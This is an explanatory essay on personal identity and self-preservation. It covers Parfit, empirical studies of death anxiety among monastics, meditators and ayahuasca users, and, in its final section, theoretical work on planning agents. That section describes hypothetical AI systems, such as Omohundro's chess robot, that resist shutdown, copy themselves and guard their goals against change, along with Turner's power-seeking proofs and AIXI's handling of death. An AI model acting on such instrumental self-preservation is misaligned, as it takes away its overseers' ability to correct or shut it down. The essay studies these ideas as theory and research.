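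| Offer | Protects its body | Protects Relation R | Protects strict identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransportation to Mars instead of a spaceship | Takes the spaceship | Takes whichever is cheaper and more reliable | Takes the spaceship if identity requires the same brain; otherwise could take either |
| A scan that makes a Replica but leaves the original with days to live | Refuses | Could accept | Refuses |
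| Division while healthy | Refuses | Could accept, with some practical worries | Refuses |
| Division when its body is about to die | Gains nothing | Accepts | Asks the surgeons to transplant one half of its brain and destroy the other |

The last request looks perverse, but it follows from caring only about strict identity, because destroying a healthy half of the brain would make the agent identical to the person with the other half. Teletransportation could create a similar problem. In one of Parfit's variations, the signal to Mars also reaches Io, a moon of Jupiter, where scientists use it to make a second Replica. If identity is Relation R without branching, the person on Mars stops being the original traveller when the second Replica wakes up, although nobody on Mars notices any change. An agent would therefore have a reason to sabotage the machine on Io if it protected strict identity,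 but not if it protected Relation R.

Each agent preserves something and would resist a threat to it. The agent that protects strict identity might enter the teletransporter if it were persuaded to accept reductionism, but that wouldn't make it indifferent to losing its memories and plans. The same could be true of a computer program whose owner offers to copy it and delete the original.

Protecting Relation R may also take more self-representation than protecting a body. Reflexes and a body map could keep a body safe from many dangers, but an agent comparing a spaceship with a teletransporter has to know which memories, intentions and traits each would preserve. Reductionism therefore doesn't support the idea that an agent can plan its survival without representing itself.

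An agent that protects Relation R might also take less care of its distant future. Connectedness usually weakens over the years, and Parfit argues that this can make it rational for a person to care less about her further future. On this view, a boy who starts smoking, knowing that it may give him a painful death, is not necessarily irrational. Parfit still thinks such imprudence deserves criticism, and suggests that it is immoral.

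### Whether Relation R gives a reason for concern

The argument from division shows at most that Relation R is as good as ordinary survival. Someone could accept this and still hold what Parfit calls the extreme claim, that neither gives us a reason for special concern about our own futures. The extreme claim assumes that only a deep further fact of identity could give a person such a reason, and that there is no such fact. The moderate claim also denies the deep fact, but holds that Relation R can provide the reason by itself. Since R normally holds between a person and her future self, she normally has a reason for special concern.

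Richard Swinburne accepts the first premise of the extreme claim, that physical and psychological continuity have no value in themselves, but he avoids the conclusion because he believes in the deep fact. Perry, the reductionist who introduced the essential indexical, comes close to the extreme claim. Parfit reports that Perry thinks he has no more reason to prevent his own future pain than a stranger's, unless the pain would interfere with his present projects. Someone who agreed could still look after herself to finish her work.

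One argument for the moderate claim compares concern for oneself with concern for one's children. Parents have reasons for special concern about their children even though they aren't identical with them, so perhaps Relation R can also provide reasons for special concern about one's own future. Parfit rejects this argument because a defender of the extreme claim can ask why parents should care now about what will happen to their children later. Moreover, a parent who dreads a child's operation doesn't anticipate feeling the child's pain, and perhaps only a deep fact could justify anticipating one's own pain. Parfit concludes that both claims are defensible and says he knows of no argument that refutes either.

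### Concern without the belief

People will probably go on caring about their own futures, whatever reasons they have. Parfit points out that evolution would have favoured this special concern whether or not it was justified, since animals without it would have been more likely to die before passing on their genes. He concludes that the fact that everyone has this concern is no evidence that it is justified.

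The same point counts against the belief claim if we read it causally. On that reading, people have special concern for their futures because they believe in a persisting self, and would lose the concern if they lost the belief. Natural selection acts on what animals do, and an animal that dreads injury will avoid it whether or not it has any view about personal identity. This doesn't settle the matter, because selection might have produced the concern through an innate belief in a persisting self.

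After Parfit became a reductionist, he cared less about his future, but he would still have been greatly distressed to learn that he would be in great pain. He could "stun" his natural concern by going over the arguments, but it soon revived. This suggests that believing in a deep self strengthens the concern but is not necessary for it. However, Parfit expected never to lose this intuitive belief completely. He compared its effect to being afraid at a skyscraper window while knowing that one is safe. Someone who holds that the concern depends on the belief could therefore say that he kept some of the concern because he kept some of the belief.

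The belief claim could instead mean that special concern is *justified* only if there is a persisting self. That is close to the first premise of the extreme claim, and we can't tell from evolution whether it is true.

The philosopher Mark Johnston denies that ordinary self-concern ever depended on belief in a deep self. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk, 2022) draws on Johnston's debate with Parfit about the place of ordinary concerns in a naturalistic world. Johnston holds that people care about their own good directly, as they care about their friends, not because they have first concluded that they have souls. Showing that there are no souls therefore removes a picture that some people have of their concern, but the concern itself can stay as it was. He thinks it could be reasonable to extend self-concern to both people who result when one person divides, but that such a rare case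 doesn't show that identity is unimportant in ordinary life.

Parfit can answer that once we know all the physical and psychological facts, whether a future person will be me is only a question about language, like whether some trees on a hill form a copse, and that it would be strange to care much about such a question. But Johnston doesn't claim that people care about a word. A museum visitor can care about a statue without caring about bronze, even though the statue consists in nothing else. So a person's importance need not come entirely from the facts in which her existence consists.

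If Johnston is right about the basis of self-concern, the causal version of the belief claim is false. Parfit's imaginary cases may well show that many people believe in a deep self, but not that this belief is why they care about their futures.

### What argument can change

Parfit found reductionism consoling. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared, other people seemed closer, and his death seemed less bad. He thought the Buddha would have agreed with him, and he printed Buddhist texts in an appendix to the book. Parfit later acknowledged that the match isn't exact, because some of those texts deny that persons exist.

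In *So It Goes*, Velleman (2006) argues that really losing the sense of an enduring self would change far more than this. He traces that sense to memory and anticipation. When he remembers blowing out the candles on a cake in 1957, he pictures the scene as a five-year-old saw it and conflates the boy who saw the cake with the man who remembers it. One complete self then seems to have been present both times. Because this self seems to move from moment to moment, future events seem to approach it and past ones to recede. Velleman thinks that without the sense of such a self, time would no longer seem to pass.

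Velleman therefore doubts that Parfit found the right remedy. Weaker ties to one's past and future offer only the "cold comfort of having nothing to lose". Moving through the tunnel was what made it distressing, and Parfit still felt that time was passing. Velleman accepts the arguments against an enduring self but says that they haven't changed his experience, and he thinks that no argument could. That would explain why Buddhists prescribe long training in meditation. His evidence that the illusions of an enduring self and of passing time go together is modest. He tends to lose track of himself and the time when absorbed in a book or a sport, but absorption might leave little attention for either.

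Parfit also expected fairly little from argument. Summarizing his position in *A Response* (1987), he claimed only that giving up false beliefs about identity *might* affect some of our emotions. Nagel had once said that nobody could believe the reductionist view, and the Buddha had said that it was possible but very hard. Parfit agreed with the Buddha, but by belief he meant accepting the view on reflection while some doubt remained at another level. That puts him closer to the monk Khemaka, who had given up every view of self but still had the sense "I am", than to an arahant.

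Meditation may also cast doubt on Relation R. In *What Matters in Psychological Continuity*, Greene and Sullivan argue that the details of imaginary cases can bias people's answers. They discuss the philosopher Jeff McMahan's case of a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years, most likely happy ones, but would erase her memories and radically change her personality. Many people would be reluctant to take it. Greene and Sullivan compare her to an eighteen-year-old from a working-class family who wins a scholarship to a distant elite university. Going there will permanently change her personality, desires and values. That change seems much less threatening, perhaps because it sounds like an improvement. The comparison is imperfect, since the student keeps her memories.

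Greene and Sullivan add that several meditative traditions consider it a delusion to identify with one's memories, thoughts or personality. They suggest that self-concern might instead be based on an underlying form of experience that changes less. Meditators' reports can show how experience seems after training, but they don't by themselves show what it is rational to protect. Still, a patient who accepted the suggestion would have less reason to refuse McMahan's treatment, which might let them live to eighty.

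## Fear of death in people who reject or lose the sense of self

Parfit thought that giving up belief in a deep self might make death seem less bad, and Buddhists promise more than that to people who train for long enough. Psychologists have since asked people who reject or lose the sense of self how much they fear death, but their studies concern three different things. Some people come to *believe*, from a book or a teacher, that there is no lasting self. Others *temporarily lose* the sense of being a separate self, for minutes in meditation or for hours on a drug. Others, after years of practice, have a *lasting change* in how they experience themselves, which continues in everyday life. Evidence about beliefs bears mainly on the belief claim, that special concern for one's own future requires believing in a self that persists. Testing the urgency claim requires people whose sense of self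 has changed, because that claim concerns how people experience themselves.

### Monks and nuns who deny a lasting self

In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared Tibetan monks and nuns at monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. They expected the monastics to fear death least. They also asked 30 senior Tibetan scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

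About 520 people rated how connected they were, in personality, values and other traits, to the person they would be in a week, a year and five years. They also rated their agreement that an essential core of them stays exactly the same throughout life. A group of 1,585 people completed a 31-item questionnaire about why dying in a year would frighten them. Four items concern self-annihilation, such as fearing death "because of the loss and destruction of the self".

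In a final task, 1,181 people imagined having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same disease. The time the stranger would gain rose in ten steps from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
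|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (nonreligious) |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | Not reported | 1.53 | 2.23 | Not asked |

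The monastics feared self-annihilation far more than any other group did, although their doctrine is supposed to remove this fear. It was the only fear on which they stood out. Over all 31 items on fear of death, which also cover punishment after death and the effect on one's family, they scored about the same as most of the other groups. Most of the monastics would have kept the medicine even if it gave the stranger more than five extra years of life.

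The lay Buddhists' answers are less striking but also count against the prediction. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese mostly rejected a core self, while Hindus and Americans mostly accepted one, yet these groups did not differ significantly in their fear of self-annihilation. So even without the monastics, the study provides no evidence that denying a core self makes people less afraid of self-annihilation.

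### Why the monastics might still be afraid

The monastics could in principle have misread the scale, which would explain their scores. Participants marked each reason for fear from 1, "totally correct", to 7, "totally incorrect", and Nichols and colleagues then reversed the numbers. If the monastics had read the scale backwards, their true average would be 2.26, almost the same as the scholars' ideal. There is no direct evidence that they did, and the lay Tibetans' answers to a questionnaire in the same language show no such pattern. Misreading the scale also wouldn't explain why so many monastics kept the medicine.

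Culture may affect what people are willing to report. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of Tibetan Buddhist practice, describes practitioners who fear death because they understand it intimately, and who use that fear to work against their attachments. A monk who considers fear of death useful may admit to it more readily than an American. But the scholars came from the same tradition and said that a good Buddhist should fear self-annihilation very little. The monastics gave the approved answer about the self, with every one of them rating their connectedness to the person they would be in five years at zero. They also had strong reason to give the approved answer about fear, so their admission of it is more believable.

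Nichols and colleagues consider whether the monastics kept the medicine because they expected to do more good with six months than a stranger would. That might explain the choice, but not their fear of death. The monastics could also have feared death before they adopted the doctrine that there is no lasting self. 95 per cent of them said they used the doctrine as a reason not to fear death, and people who are especially afraid may find such a reason most useful. A survey taken at one time can't rule this out.

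Nichols and colleagues prefer the explanation that the monastics accept the doctrine but still feel that they persist. When people remember a first kiss, it seems to have happened to *them*, however much they have changed. Velleman also attributed this feeling to memory. Nichols and colleagues find it even in the autobiographies of revered Tibetan teachers. In *The Life of Milarepa*, the narrator recalls finding his mother's bones and being overcome with grief, and he sounds like someone describing his own experience.

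They add that the doctrine may remove the belief that a self passes from one life to the next. The monastics would then expect death to end the only self they feel they have, whereas Christians and Hindus expect theirs to survive. The monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, which would fit this explanation if they expect a next life but don't feel that it will be theirs.

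None of the monastics was a long-term meditator, so Buddhist philosophers would expect them to have lost at most their learned view of the self and kept the innate one. If so, the results are compatible with the Buddhist promise, which depends on realising the doctrine and not just accepting it. The results still count against the belief claim if a belief is what someone sincerely affirms, because these people deny a persisting self yet choose six more months of life for themselves over years for a stranger. A defender of the claim can reply that the feeling of persisting is itself a belief, but Nichols and colleagues inferred that feeling largely from the fear and did not measure it separately.

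The study can't settle whether fear of death is *rational* without a lasting self, which is what Parfit's extreme claim is about. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* separates that question from whether a selfless attitude would comfort anyone, and treats the study as evidence about comfort.

### Whether people ordinarily take themselves to be such selves

The idea that the monastics kept an innate sense of self assumes that people have one. To argue that they do, Garfield, who co-wrote the study, relies in his book *Losing Ourselves* on the thought experiment about exchanging one's body or mind. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Evan Thompson replies that the exercise could have produced the belief it seems to reveal. He suggests that we may ordinarily experience ourselves as agents engaged with the world, and identify with a detached owner of body and mind only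 when someone leads us to imagine ourselves that way. To rule this out, he says, Garfield would need an independently tested psychological theory of the everyday sense of self that predicts how people respond to the exercise.

The answers about a core self can't replace such a theory. Americans and Hindus averaged about 5.4 out of 7, so many people will agree that something in them never changes. But someone could agree because she thinks her sense of humour will last, without believing in a separate owner of her mind. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese scored lower, so people's stated views also vary a good deal with their culture. An innate sense of self might exist despite these differences, but the questionnaire wasn't designed to detect it.

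If Thompson is right, fear of death may never have depended on belief in an inner owner. Removing the belief would then leave the fear unchanged, which is roughly what the lay Buddhists' answers suggest and what Johnston's account of self-concern would predict.

### One's own face under a word for death

Questionnaires record only what people know about their fear and choose to say. The neuroscientist Yair Dor-Ziderman and colleagues looked for a more automatic response in *Prediction-based neural mechanisms for shielding the self from existential threat* (2019). According to Live Science's *Your Brain 'Shields' Itself from the Existential Threat of Death*, 24 people took part. Each saw a word that was either related to death or merely unpleasant. Below it, either their own face or a stranger's appeared several times, followed by a blend of the two. The brain normally produces a small response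 when a repeated image changes, and the researchers recorded this response through the magnetic fields that brain activity generates.

The researchers detected the response about a quarter of a second after the blended face in every condition except the one where participants had been looking at their own face under a death-related word. They took this to mean that the brain treats death as something that happens to other people. The size of the effect also predicted fear of death, which they measured partly by how slowly people answered questions about dying.

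Thirty-eight experienced meditators did the same task in *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025). Their brains did respond to the change when their own face appeared under a death-related word, which Dor-Ziderman and his colleagues interpret as acceptance of death. The meditators with the strongest signs of acceptance also tended to describe losing the self in meditation as pleasant.

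These results fit the urgency claim, since a weaker sense of self seems to go with less defensiveness about death. However, the meditators could still represent themselves and distinguish themselves from others. Their brains responded more strongly to changes in their own face than in a stranger's, whichever kind of word was above it. Losing the self also doesn't seem to be the only way to change the response to death. According to Fundação Bial's *Understanding the brain mechanisms of death denial*, a report on the research it funded, prolonged exposure to severe circumstances that bring death to mind changes it too.

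The meditators may also have had less to fear, because half of them were at least 80 per cent certain that consciousness continues after death. This was also the most common view among the 45 other practitioners interviewed for *Advanced Meditators' meaning, sense, and emotions related to the end of life*, 40 per cent of whom held it. Someone who expects her awareness to survive may be calm about death for the same reason as a Christian who expects heaven.

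### Losing the self for a few hours

Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin and LSD can cause ego dissolution, a temporary loss of the sense of being separate from the world. *Confronting mortality* (Cohorst and Kajonius, 2026) combined eight studies that measured death anxiety before and after people took a psychedelic. On average, death anxiety fell by 0.70 standard deviations, a fairly large drop. It tended to fall more in people who had more intense mystical experiences, which often include a feeling of unity with everything, though this result was borderline (*p* = 0.050).

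Comparing people's fear of death before and after they take a psychedelic can't separate the drug's effect from the effect of expecting it to work. *A scoping review of the effects of serotonergic psychedelics* (Barr, Giese and Moreton, 2025) covered 31 studies and identified expectation and placebo effects as major gaps in the research. Even in trials that tried to hide who had received the drug, the therapists or participants could often tell. A few people also become more afraid of death. In one survey of people who believed they had encountered God, mostly on psychedelics, 70 per cent said they feared death less afterwards and 3 per cent said they feared it more.

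Two studies of people who regularly drink ayahuasca, an Amazonian psychedelic brew, help to separate temporary loss of the sense of self from lasting change. *Embracing change* (David, Berkovich-Ohana and Dor-Ziderman, 2025) compared 54 experienced users with 53 people who had never taken a psychedelic. The users reported less fear of death and less avoidance of it. Being at ease with change statistically explained the difference, while belief in an afterlife and knowing that everything changes did not. This fits the gap between the monastics' doctrine and their fear. Users who had experienced stronger ego dissolution were more at ease with change, though being at ease with change may also have made ego dissolution easier.

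In *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (2025) then gave the face task to 50 ayahuasca users. The users had attended 58 ceremonies on average and rated their strongest experience of ego dissolution at 83 out of 100. They reported much less fear of death than the original 24 participants, by 1.16 standard deviations, and somewhat less than the meditators. Yet the brain response that was missing in the original group was also missing in the users. The three groups differed only when the participant's own face appeared under a death-related word, and group membership explained about 8 per cent of the variation in that response.

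Repeatedly losing the sense of self for a few hours therefore doesn't seem to produce the change found in meditators. Dor-Ziderman and colleagues suggest that attention training explains the difference, but nobody assigned people to meditate or take ayahuasca, and the groups took part at different times. The results also make it less clear what the response missing in meditators measures. Among the ayahuasca users, this response was unrelated to fear of death, and those who showed it more strongly were, if anything, more satisfied with their lives.

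These studies also measured fear at the wrong time to test the urgency claim, which is about whether someone can feel that her life is in danger while her sense of self is gone. The ayahuasca users had taken no psychedelics for at least 28 days, so their answers show how people feel afterwards.

### When the loss itself is frightening

Reports of fear during the loss of the sense of self come mainly from people for whom it went badly. In *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here*, Lindahl and Britton (2019) interviewed 68 Western Buddhist meditators about difficulties in their practice. Forty-nine described a change in their sense of self, and Lindahl and Britton sorted these changes into six types. Five were changes in people's life story, in their feeling of owning their bodies or thoughts, in their feeling of controlling their actions, in where they seemed to be located, and in the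 boundary between themselves and the world. The sixth was loss of the basic sense of existing.

Of these 49 people, 27 were distressed by the changes and 22 had trouble functioning. The more types of change someone reported, the more likely they were to be impaired, though the correlation was modest (*r* = 0.35) and accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation. Weakened boundaries were the most common change and the least often accompanied by impairment, which affected 24 per cent of the people who reported them, compared with 50 per cent of those who had lost the basic sense of existing.

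Albahari had asked how anyone could lose the whole sense of self without a debilitating illness, and Lindahl and Britton offer these results as a first answer. The results lend some support to Damasio's view that people need a sense of self to cope, and unlike his evidence, they don't come from patients with seizures or strokes. Nearly half of the 49 meditators had no history of psychiatric illness or trauma. But Lindahl and Britton deliberately recruited people who had run into difficulties, so the figures can't show how often losing the self is harmful. Some of the meditators found the same kinds of change liberating.

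One woman's experience is nearly a counterexample to the urgency claim. After a retreat devoted to the teaching of no-self, she was walking the last two blocks home when she froze, too terrified to take another step. "I was gone, I was lost — there was nothing there," she recalled. She was agoraphobic for nine years. If she really had lost her sense of being a bounded self, she felt overwhelming alarm without it. But she also described becoming very small, which suggests that some sense of herself remained, and it isn't clear that she feared for her life. Albahari would take the terror as proof of a remaining self. To decide whether this is a counterexample, we would need to know what she was afraid of, and whether she felt the terror while her sense of self was absent or alternated between the two.

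Another meditator's sense of his own boundary expanded to include his cushion instead of disappearing. When people walked close to the cushion, he felt as if they were trampling on him. As in the rubber-hand illusion, the feeling of threat extended to an object that had come to feel like part of him.

### Fear is not the same as self-protection

None of these studies observed people protecting themselves from danger.

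| Study | What differed between people | How researchers measured fear or distress | Evidence about protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols and colleagues | Belief about the self | Questionnaire | Imagined choice about medicine |
| *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* | Long-term meditation, possibly a lasting change | Questionnaire and brain response | None |
| David and colleagues | Repeated temporary loss | Questionnaires and reaction times | Self-reported avoidance of death |
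| Dor-Ziderman and colleagues | Repeated temporary loss | Questionnaires, reaction times and brain response | None |
| Lindahl and Britton | Temporary and lasting losses | Interviews | Incidental remarks |

The choice about medicine comes closest to measuring self-protective behaviour, but it was hypothetical, and Nichols and colleagues call for studies of actual behaviour. Such studies matter because neurological patients show that fear and self-protection do not always occur together, so someone who says she no longer fears death may still look both ways before crossing the road.

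Two of Lindahl and Britton's interviews suggest that ordinary care can continue through such a loss. One woman went on feeding herself and going to the bathroom on "automatic pilot", with no sense that she was the one doing it. Another felt for a year that she was eight to ten inches to the right of her body. She felt nothing for her two young children, but still got them ready and put them to bed. But these are routines, and neither woman describes facing a new danger.

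Researchers may already have suitable participants for the carbon dioxide test that SM's panic suggested. In *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations*, Trautwein, Schweitzer and colleagues asked 46 long-term meditators to weaken their sense of being an embodied self. If some of them agreed to take the test in that state, researchers could record what they did and what they felt. If a meditator tore off the mask in terror with no sense that anyone was suffocating, that would be strong evidence against the urgency claim. If she took it off calmly, that would fit the claim, and she would have protected herself without urgency.

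## Planning agents that protect themselves as a means to a goal

A meditator who calmly took off the mask would be protecting herself without urgency. Computer scientists have described machines that would do something similar because staying in operation would help them reach a goal. This is instrumental self-preservation, which protects one's existence as a means to something else, whereas final self-preservation protects it for its own sake. Idealised agents are a good test of the planning claim, which is that flexible, foresighted self-preservation requires a self-representation. Their inventors specify them completely, so we can check whether any part represents the agent.

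### A chess robot with a reason to stay on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the best-known argument that planning agents will protect themselves as a means to a goal in 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on his paper, he considers any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play if it is switched off or destroyed, so actions that lead to this have very little value by its own standards, and it will try to prevent them. Omohundro later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

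The argument works for almost any goal, not just chess. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) stresses that it doesn't assume a wish to live. The argument implies only that a capable system with a goal may have a reason to protect itself, not that every AI system will.

Omohundro expects the chess robot to copy itself onto other machines and to guard its goals against change, because a future version with different goals might stop playing chess. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an exception to self-preservation in which the weaker of two AI systems with the same goals may destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control. Parfit's arguments suggested that an agent might protect its body, its psychological continuity or its strict identity. The chess robot would protect any of these only as far as doing so helped it play chess.

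Omohundro also argues that advanced planners will have a strong drive to model themselves. If he is right, most of them will have self-models. But his reason is that they will want to improve their own software and hardware, and a careless change could ruin their pursuit of their goals. This doesn't show that a robot needs a self-model to avoid being switched off.

### A robot that waters seedlings

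Suppose a robot earns one point for every tray of seedlings that has water at the end of a ten-minute shift. Once it reaches the greenhouse, it can water one tray a minute. The direct corridor there takes one minute, but there is a 30 per cent chance that a cleaner in the corridor will switch the robot off. A detour takes three minutes and is safe.

| Route | Trays if the robot arrives | Chance that it arrives | Expected trays, no spare robot | Expected trays, with a spare |
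|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 9 | 70% | 6.3 | 9 |
| Detour | 7 | 100% | 7 | 7 |

Without a spare, a robot that maximises its expected points takes the detour. It gets no points for being on and loses none for being off. Being off is bad only because the robot can't water any trays once it is off.

In the last column, an equally good spare robot takes over immediately if the cleaner switches off the first one. Nine trays get water by the corridor route whether or not that happens, so the first robot takes the corridor to save two minutes, despite a 30 per cent chance of being shut down. It protects itself only when staying on affects how many trays get water.

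*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that most goals favour avoiding shutdown in certain environments. For example, suppose the robot must end up permanently in the greenhouse, the potting shed or the off state, and its designer assigns these places rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per minute in some order. Off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the best plan avoids it in the other four. If there were 99 rooms instead of two, off would have the highest reward in only 1% of the possible orders.

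The general proof uses the same idea. Turner and colleagues take any goal, consider every goal made by rearranging its rewards among the states, and show that the versions favouring a particular permanent state never outnumber those favouring the alternatives. This applies to staying in the potting shed as much as to being switched off. But if the rooms are connected, a robot can also pass through the shed on its way somewhere better, which is impossible once it is off.

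Turner and colleagues also define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many goals. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that can't leave the off state can expect ½ per minute. A robot free to choose between two rooms can expect ⅔, the average of the higher of two such numbers. In another example, they keep the video game Pac-Man's rules of movement but vary the rewards. Under most reward functions, it is best to avoid dying immediately, although few of these functions resemble the game's own score.

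These results cover only optimal behaviour in environments that have a finite number of states and that the agent can observe fully. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards collected briefly along the way don't count. In "most goals", every rearrangement of the rewards has equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose.

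Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes the assumption of optimality and extends the theory to learned behaviour. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes such theorems as showing tendencies across possible goals, not facts about any particular agent. Whether trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable is still an open question, and Turner has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

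### What in the model stands for the robot

To choose a route, the watering robot needs a model that lists possible situations, the chances of moving between them, and the number of trays it can water in each. The model includes the robot's position. This item has the function of tracking the robot, and it would be wrong if the robot had taken a wrong turn, so it meets both conditions for being a representation. It is unclear whether it represents the robot or only one fact about the robot, and the same difficulty arose for the bacterial receptor Aer and for maps of blood sugar. On a generous view it is a self-representation, and the planning claim still holds. But it contains very little information about the robot, and none about where the robot's casing ends or what happened to it yesterday.

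An engineer could remove even the robot's position from the model by writing it from the robot's point of view, as with the warehouse controller that relied on its own sensors. AIXI, a more general agent, is built in roughly this way.

### An agent outside its own world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking learner. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI starts by considering every environment that a computer program could describe, with exponentially more weight on simpler ones. It updates these weights as observations arrive and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent does better on average across environments weighted this way. No computer could carry out the full calculation, so AIXI is only a standard for comparison.

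In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as acting on its environment from outside. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar player, Alexei, who can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself.

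This creates a problem if the machine running AIXI is part of the world. Suppose the machine controls a robot arm holding an anvil above the machine itself. Each of AIXI's hypotheses takes actions as input and returns observations and rewards. A hypothesis could describe the machine as an ordinary metal box that the anvil would flatten, and still accept actions and return rewards afterwards. If such hypotheses had most of the weight, AIXI might drop the anvil to earn a small reward and predict that it would carry on as before. Nothing it had observed would count against this prediction, because nothing had ever crushed the machine.

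In *Anvil Problem*, Fox traces the difficulty to AIXI's lack of a self-model. Fox also mentions a proposed fix, which would redefine how AIXI behaves in situations its own choices would not have led to. Supporters of this fix think it might be enough in practice.

Another repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter show that one such agent, joint AIXI, can fail at very easy tasks. In one environment, each observation repeats the agent's last action, but they prove that for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never reliably learns this pattern. Rescaling its predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments.

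The failure occurs when an adversary picks a sequence of actions that joint AIXI might never choose itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that Wyeth and Hutter introduced joint AIXI to illustrate these failures, not as a solution. Their proofs are about prediction and don't show whether joint AIXI would drop the anvil. They do show that including one's own actions in a model of the world doesn't guarantee a good model of the actions or the world.

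### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AIXI's predictions already include a probability of its death. In an ordinary forecast, the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. AIXI's can add up to less, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output and no general method can identify them all in advance. Suppose that, after some action, AIXI gives one observation a 60 per cent probability, another 30 per cent, and every other observation zero. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10 per cent as the probability of death, meaning that the agent receives no further observations and takes no further actions.

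They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this missing probability exactly like the probability of entering a permanent state with zero reward. Neither that state nor its reward value has to appear anywhere in the agent. They conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it.

Martin and colleagues first consider a version of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start. If its rewards are never negative and it can still get some positive reward by living, it avoids any action that means certain death. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can, because death's reward of zero is higher than the negative total it would get by living.

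*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of the calculation. At each step, a safe action earns 1. A risky action earns 2, but half the time it kills the agent before the reward arrives. Rewards count for one half at the first step, one quarter at the second, and so on.

- Always acting safely is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.
- Always taking the risk is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, because the chance of being alive to collect a reward also halves at each step.

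The agent therefore plays safe. Subtracting 1 from both rewards would make no difference to an agent that couldn't die, since the risky action would still earn 1 more than the safe one. For this agent, however, the subtraction makes the safe action worth 0 and the risky one worth ⅓, so it takes the risk. It makes the same predictions as before and chooses differently only because the value of staying alive has changed.

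Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should count as death. A program may stop producing output because it is a poor predictor, in which case the missing probability reflects ignorance about what comes next. One way to handle this ignorance is to evaluate each policy as if the worst possible continuation filled the gap. If the lowest possible reward is 0, that continuation gives no reward, and the policy has the same value as if the gap meant death. In the original example, though, the lowest reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, which makes the risky policy worth 4/3, more than the safe one.

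| Safe and risky rewards | Value of always acting safely | Value of risk if the gap is death | Value of risk if the gap is ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | ⅔ | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −⅓ | −5/3 |

If the missing probability represents ignorance, the risky policy is better by ⅓ in every row, and the agent shows no special caution about its own end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually matches a real chance of death. They note that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. So AIXI's self-preservation depends on where the reward scale starts and on what the missing probability means.

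Martin and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity could be useful, because an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself as soon as it could, before it was powerful enough to threaten people. They acknowledge that a suicidal machine would be dangerous in other ways.

AIXI has more trouble learning about death than planning around it. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to a safe world and to one that has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. If it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous world falls from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent, even if that world is the real one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes eventually falls to zero, because it can never observe its own death. It can still expect to die if it does something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff it has always avoided,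 because it has no evidence that jumping is safe.

### The least that foresighted self-protection needs

The version of AIXI that knows its environment avoids certain death, although no part of it needs to represent the agent or its death. This seems to be a counterexample to the planning claim, but its strength depends on the environment.

In a world where pulling a certain lever ends everything, the model could simply record that no observations follow the lever. If the world instead contains a hundred computers, and observations stop only when an anvil lands on number 17, a model that follows the computers' positions has to connect number 17's position to the end of the observations to predict when they will stop. The part that tracks number 17 then serves as a self-representation, even if it isn't labelled as one, much like the warehouse controller's "this is unit 3".

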